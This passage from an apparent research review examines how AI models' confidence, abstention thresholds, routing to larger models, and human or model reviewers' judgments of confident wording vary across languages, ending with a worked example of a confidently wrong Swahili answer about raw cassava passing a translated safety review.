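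| Decision model and task | Errors among accepted, English | Errors, European languages and Chinese | Errors, Hindi to Urdu | Accepted, English | Accepted, Hindi to Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, XNLI | 3.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 63% | 37% |
| Perplexity Decider, XNLI | 4.5% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 93% | 82% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, XNLI | 2.3% | 11.0% | 17.4% | 70% | 41% |
| Kev-4B, XNLI | 5.1% | 12.6% | 22.4% | 78% | 52% |
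| Jev, MASSIVE | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity Decider, MASSIVE | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 59% | 43% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, MASSIVE | 3.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 81% | 62% |
| Kev-4B, MASSIVE | 6.6% | 8.0% | 11.3% | 49% | 23% |

On XNLI, the thresholds let through too many errors even in German and French, where the six models with usable results had error rates of 7.8% to 12.4%, and 8.4% to 13.2% when the test was repeated on new questions. On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer answers than in English. Jev accepted 47% of requests in English and 11% in Swahili. An assistant that used this threshold would take few wrong actions for a Swahili speaker, but the speaker would usually have to wait for a person.

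Yao and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a fixed threshold of 0.9. On voice-assistant requests, errors among accepted answers never exceeded 8.2% in any language on any of their three interfaces. On XNLI, they reached 29% in Urdu for gpt-6-luna. (Translating requests into English recovers much of the lost coverage at this threshold.)

The XNLI problem may come partly from its labels. Annotators labelled the English sentences, and the test's makers copied those labels to the translations, so a correct answer can count as an error if the translation changes the meaning slightly. This can't be tested directly with these results, but Du and colleagues' models scored 4.7 points higher in French with a language model's translation than with the human one. In German the gain was only 0.4 points, yet German thresholds failed too, so poor translations probably aren't the whole explanation.

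Temperatures set in English showed the same split between tasks. Šuppa and Kopčan applied them to the option probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Across the 12 languages, its ECE fell from 13–20% to 3–9% on MASSIVE but barely changed on XNLI, from 13–35% to 12–30%.

Conformal sets on XNLI also fell short of their target outside English. They were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and in English they did. For the same six models, the rate fell to 80–83% in the European languages and Chinese, and to 65–76% in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. Most sets still contained about one of the three options, so users would see no sign that the guarantee had failed. gpt-6-luna's sets did better because they grew from 1.5 options in English to 1.7 in the last group, where they contained the right answer 85% of the time.

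A good average error rate on MASSIVE-like tasks also doesn't show that thresholds set in English will work in other languages. Brom and Weigang set thresholds for Jev in English to guarantee 95% accuracy, but the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language varieties. They judged each variety by how often the guarantee failed, which is a stricter test than an average.

Checking ECE in each language wouldn't reliably reveal the loss of coverage. Yao and colleagues found that gpt-6-luna's ECE on voice-assistant requests was within 1.8 points of the English value in every language, while its coverage was up to 32 points lower. If a model's confidence in Javanese falls in line with its accuracy, the model is well calibrated but clears the threshold less often.

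Translating the instructions can widen the gap. In most of these tests, the question and the options stayed in English. When Yao and colleagues also translated them into the user's language, English's lead among requests answered correctly in both languages grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on gpt-6-luna, but changed by less than three points on the other two interfaces.

### Does miscalibration follow the task or the language?

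In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) concludes instead that a decision model needs new calibration when the task changes, but much less when only the language changes. Imam's company sells Zuse, a family of three decision models for 27 European languages.

The comparison used reading questions from Belebele and topic questions from SIB-200, with 400 parallel items in each of 26 languages. Imam computed mean confidence minus accuracy for each language. For the largest model, the standard deviation of this difference across languages was 1.5 points, close to the 1.4 points expected from chance with 400 items. Across the 11 sources in a wider test, the difference ranged from 7 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence. The models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging grammar, so no single temperature could correct both.

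The choice of items explains much of the disagreement with Du and colleagues. In their data, the growth in overconfidence outside English depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change in accuracy | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a text (SIB-200) | −0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Reading (Belebele) | −4.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | −8.3 points | 4.2 points |
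| Sentence pairs (XNLI) | −9.8 points | 5.9 points |

Imam's parallel items came from the two tasks at the top of this table, where Du and colleagues also found little or moderate growth.

The choice of language also matters. Du and colleagues measured growth of 0.8 or 0.9 points in German, French and Spanish, and between 2.7 and 3.5 in Tamil, Thai and Swahili. But language can't be the only explanation, because thresholds on XNLI failed even in German and French.

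Imam's statistic is also poorly suited to detecting a difference between English and the other languages. Suppose English is perfectly calibrated and the other 25 languages are all overconfident by 2 points. With sampling noise of 1.4 points, the standard deviation across the 26 languages would be about 1.45 points, barely more than the 1.4 expected from noise alone.

Training is a weaker explanation. Imam trained Zuse for the languages in the test, which could have kept its confidence in line with its accuracy. But when Du and colleagues added other languages to the training data, the increase in overconfidence got smaller for Gemma 4, stayed about the same for Qwen3.8 and got slightly larger for Qwen3.5. Imam hasn't disclosed Zuse's training data and trained almost every version only once, so nobody else can check how much its training contributed.

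Imam's point about tasks still holds. A threshold set for 5% errors on one half of an English test gave 8.9% errors on the other half, nearly as high as the Tamil rate in the study by Du and colleagues. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports a similar problem with temperatures. On new kinds of text, a temperature fitted on the old kind left its encoders with an ECE of 10% to 12%, and one fitted on the new kind lowered it to about 6%.

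How much a change of language affects calibration seems to depend on the task. In Tamil, overconfidence grew by 8.4 points on knowledge questions but changed by at most about a point on reasoning tasks. An operator adding Tamil can probably keep the English threshold for a service that sorts news by topic, but not for one that answers exam questions.

### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

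An application can send uncertain questions to a larger model instead of a person. This saves money only if the application sends a limited share of its questions, so sending more questions in one language leaves less of the budget for questions in others.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this with small text models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and larger ones of 3 or 4 billion from the same families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2). The questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the gap between the small model's two most probable options:

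$$m = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

They pooled all four languages and sent the half of the questions with the smallest gaps to the larger model. On reading and topic questions, accuracy was 1.4 to 5.6 points higher than with a random half. On exam questions it was hardly better than random, because the small models were often confident and wrong. The small models got 63% to 86% wrong even among the fifth of exam questions where they were most confident.

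| Language | Share sent to the larger model | Accuracy, pooled ranking | Accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

The small models were more confident in English, so a smaller share of English questions went to the larger model than in any other language. As a result, accuracy in English was 1.35 points lower than with a system that sends half of the questions in each language to the larger model. Accuracy in the other languages was 0.3 to 0.6 points higher, though it remained highest in English by a wide margin. These figures are averages over nine combinations of model family and test.

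Some imbalances were larger than the averages suggest. With Qwen3 on reading questions, the share sent to the larger model differed by 30 percentage points between languages. Bangla had the smallest share in three of the nine combinations, and Urdu in one. Users of a low-resource language can therefore also get less help from the larger model, if the small model is overconfident in that language.

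Sending a quarter of the questions to the larger model took 28% to 58% less time than sending all of them. Sending half saved at most 32%, and for one model family it saved almost nothing, partly because the small model must answer every question before the application can decide which ones to send.

Giving each language an equal share removed the imbalance and left accuracy, averaged over the four languages, unchanged at 52.5%. The pooled ranking had therefore only moved accuracy from English to the other languages.

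## How people and reviewing models judge confidence across languages

An application can compare a model's confidence with a threshold, but a person usually has to judge it from the wording. "It's definitely cassava" and "I think it's cassava" give the same answer with different certainty. How much a reader should trust each depends on how often answers worded that way are right, and that rate can differ between languages.

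### Strong wording in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three text models on the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Model answers rarely indicate a level of certainty unless the prompt asks for one, so each prompt included ten example answers, five with phrases of certainty and five with phrases of doubt.

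Three annotators per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak ("I think"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("it is most likely") and 6 or 7 as strong ("I am 100% sure"), and the majority decided each phrase's category. Agreement between annotators was only fair to moderate, and lowest in Mandarin. Classifiers trained on these ratings categorized the phrases from the other two models, both versions of Llama 3.1.

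When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Its error rate over all answers was higher, at 19% in English and 24% in Mandarin, so its strong phrases carried some information about accuracy. Llama's strong phrases carried almost none, and the larger Llama got about 66% of the German questions wrong whether or not it used one. Much of the difference between languages therefore comes from lower accuracy that the models' wording does not reflect.

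The models also used strong phrases more often in some languages than in others. GPT-4o used them in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers, while 59% of its Japanese answers used weak phrases. These differences broadly match how linguists describe speakers of those languages. Multiplying the shares of strongly worded answers by the error rates gives about 47 strongly worded wrong answers per 1,000 questions in English, 82 in German and 144 in Mandarin.

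### Who relies on a confident answer

To measure how readers respond, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each person saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, 30 in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. People couldn't judge whether the answer was plausible because they never saw it.

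Rathi and colleagues then combined the two experiments:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strong phrase}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strong phrase})$$

| Language | GPT-4o's error rate, all answers | Error rate, strong phrases | Reliance on strong phrases | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 66% | 7.5% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 55% | 8.7% |
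| German | 22% | 15% | 62% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 79% | 11.7% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

The risk of overreliance is highest in Japanese, even though GPT-4o expressed the most doubt in that language. The same bilingual people relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones at every level of certainty, even the weakest. If "I think" is routine phrasing in Japanese, readers have little reason to treat it as a warning.

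The 55% reliance rate for French is easier to misread because the English rate averages all three groups, so comparing the two also compares different people. Within the French group, people relied on French phrases about as much as on English ones. The risk is the error rate on exam questions multiplied by the reliance rate on geography trivia, so its exact size means less than the differences between languages.

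People relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones. Models seldom add words of certainty unless prompted, so a plain "It's sweet potatoes" may mislead more users than "It's definitely sweet potatoes".

### Certainty phrases in newer models

These three models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on exam questions. No newer study appears to have repeated the comparison between languages, but two studies from 2026 tested whether text models use certainty phrases consistently.

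Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, considered that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence in a model's answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and took the share that didn't contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence. They averaged this confidence over the sentences containing a given phrase.

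For GPT-5, the average for a phrase predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with a mean error of 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on a different one. A reader who has learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one task can't assume it indicates the same on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever phrase it used, so a reader could learn little about its confidence from the phrase.

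In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, and found that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. Their correction learns a separate number for each phrase from a model's right and wrong answers. An operator could try this in Swahili, giving "labda" (perhaps) its own number, but would need labelled Swahili answers. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the operator would also have to relearn the numbers for each task.

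### What translation can do to a phrase

Hedging words rarely have exact equivalents in another language. A model answering in Japanese might end with "to omoimasu", literally "I think". A word-for-word translation may sound more doubtful to an English reader than the original did to the Japanese user. A translator who drops the phrase for more natural English turns the answer into a plain statement, the wording people trusted most. This is an inference from the differences in usage and reliance, since none of these studies translated a model's answer and measured how certain the result sounded.

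Budescu (2016) provides direct evidence of how people read probability phrases in different languages, from a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely", and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

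According to Fordham University, readers in different countries and languages interpreted expressions of uncertainty more similarly when numbers appeared next to the words. An application could also show numbers, because "90%" keeps its meaning in translation better than the Japanese "to omoimasu" ("I think"). This would help readers understand the model's stated confidence, but the number would still mislead them if the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%.

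### Readers who can't check the translation

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people use translations that may be wrong. At a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four short messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. For each one, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place described, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

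The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. Some errors only made the English odd, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others changed the meaning, and some of these made the message fit the wrong picture. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, and the right picture showed a floor covered in them. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which fitted a picture of sticky notes on a wall.

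| Knowledge of Spanish | People | Noticed odd English | Noticed changes in meaning | Accuracy with a misleading translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | no | no | lower |
| Some | 353 | yes | no | lower |
| High | 36 | yes | yes | no clear change |

Readers who knew no Spanish missed even the oddly worded English, which other English speakers had noticed when the researchers tested the material. Misleading translations lowered accuracy for everyone without strong Spanish, but no type of error significantly affected confidence. Many of the models also became less accurate without becoming less confident.

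Knowing Spanish well was the only thing that reliably helped. People who had lost points because of a misleading translation were more likely to say they had compared the two texts, but without good Spanish, comparing them didn't make people more accurate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these people used the translations because they had no other way to decide, rather than because they believed them. Being told about their mistakes made people slightly less willing to use the translator again, but someone who reviews a model's answers for a living may never get that feedback.

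The study used constructed errors and had low stakes, and only 36 participants knew Spanish well. Visitors who volunteer for a study at a language museum may also read translations more carefully than most people.

### Vision-language models as reviewers

Developers also use models to review other models' answers, both to compare systems and to train them. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 22 VLMs in this role with a benchmark called MM-JudgeBench. The reviewing model sees an image, a question and two answers, and has to pick the better answer and give a reason. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers from English into 24 other languages. These are results on the general image questions, where guessing would score 50%:

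| Reviewing VLM | Average of 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion) | 68.8% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 (14 billion) | 58.8% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 45.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |

GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in every language. The three open models in the table were 8 to 10 points less accurate in Kazakh. Kazakh was the only low-resource language in the test, so the results are weak evidence about Swahili or Yoruba.

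Over the whole test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was slightly more accurate in French (41.7%) than in English (40.2%), but below the 50% expected from random guessing in both. Individual cases can suggest the opposite. In one example, two answers described a photo of a dog tied to a bench, and one of them invented an inscription, "WATSON BOWL". Flash-Lite rejected that answer in English but preferred it in French, praising the extra detail.

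Translation quality mattered more than language for some reviewing models. When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with weaker translators, the average accuracy of the larger Qwen3-VL fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. With Gemini 3 Pro, its average was less than one percentage point below its English score. Laskar and colleagues note that the ranking of the Qwen3-VL models stayed the same, but an operator using a weak translator would still get a much less accurate reviewer.

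Answer order also affected accuracy more in other languages than in English. Swapping the two answers changed the accuracy of the InternVL3.5 models by an average of 16 points in English and 31 in the other languages, and that of Qwen3-VL by 11 and 14. The accuracies in the table average both orders, so a reviewer given each pair in only one order could be much more or less accurate, depending on which answer comes first.

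The test didn't vary how certain the answers sounded. No one has measured whether a VLM that reviews answers in Tamil is swayed by confident wording, as people are.

### Translating answers before judging them

If a reviewing model is weaker in some languages, an operator can translate the answers into English first. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 VLMs' answers to open questions about sets of images, in nine languages other than English. DeepSeek-v4-flash scored each answer against a human reference on six qualities, including accuracy and logical coherence. It then scored English translations of the same answers.

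The average score fell for all 11 VLMs, by 0.6 to 3.0 points out of 100. Gao and colleagues call the two sets of results nearly identical and take this as evidence that the reviewing model's uneven language skills don't distort the scores. The drops are small. Replacing the reviewing model with Claude Opus 4.7 changed the averages of three VLMs by 1.2 to 2.3 points.

But translation lowered every average, while the new reviewer raised some and lowered others, so the drop after translation is unlikely to be due to chance. Translation may have made the answers worse, or the reviewer may have been more lenient in the original languages. Scores from native speakers could help distinguish these explanations. The ranking also changed slightly. Gao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored above a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model before translation and below it afterwards.

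None of the six qualities was how certain an answer sounded. An answer could keep its whole score while "perhaps" disappeared from it.

### One failure from start to finish

Suppose a Swahili speaker photographs some cassava and asks a VLM, "Je, hii inaweza kuliwa mbichi?" (Can this be eaten raw?). Raw cassava can release cyanide. The VLM mistakes the cassava for sweet potatoes and replies, "Ndiyo, bila shaka. Hivi ni viazi vitamu" (Yes, without a doubt. These are sweet potatoes), and the user trusts the answer.

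Later, the company that runs the service picks this conversation for a safety review and translates the text into English. The reviewer reads "Can this be eaten raw?" and "Yes, of course. These are sweet potatoes." The original phrase "bila shaka" literally means "without doubt", but "of course" sounds more casual, so the reviewer doesn't see how confident the original answer sounded. The English is fluent and sweet potatoes are safe to eat raw, so without the photo, the reviewer has no reason to object and approves the answer.

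| Step | Closest measurement | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM is wrong in Swahili where it would be right in English | Most VLMs lost accuracy on image questions in six Indian languages | The size of the loss in Swahili |
| It words the wrong answer strongly | Text models' strongly worded answers were wrong more often outside English | The same for VLMs and for Swahili |
| The user relies on it | People relied on 55% to 79% of strongly worded openings in four languages | The same for Swahili speakers with a photo |
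| Translation changes how certain the answer sounds | None | The whole step |
| The reviewer approves the answer | Museum visitors without strong Spanish missed changes in meaning | How often reviewers approve wrong answers that are well translated |

The visitors' translations in the museum study were faulty, but in the last step here the reviewer can miss the mistake even when the translation is accurate, because the mistake is about the photo. Showing the photo to the reviewer, or to a strong reviewing VLM, would therefore help more than a better translator. (Faulty translation of a question before the model answers it is a separate problem.) Even with the image, though, GPT-5 picked the worse of two answers almost a fifth of the time, and a reviewer with only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

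Approving wrong answers also hides miscalibration if the company uses the reviews as labels. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $O$ its true overconfidence, and suppose the reviewer approves every right answer and a share $m$ of the wrong ones. The overconfidence that the company measures is then

$$O_{\text{measured}} = O - m(1-a)$$

The invented model from the first section was right 61% of the time in Swahili and overconfident by 20 points. If the reviewer approves half of its wrong answers, the company would measure overconfidence of $0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.39 \approx 0.005$, or half a point. The company would conclude that the model is well calibrated in Swahili, and any temperature or threshold it fitted to those labels would carry the same error. To estimate $m$, the company could ask a Swahili speaker to label a random sample of the reviewed answers using the photos and the original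 text.
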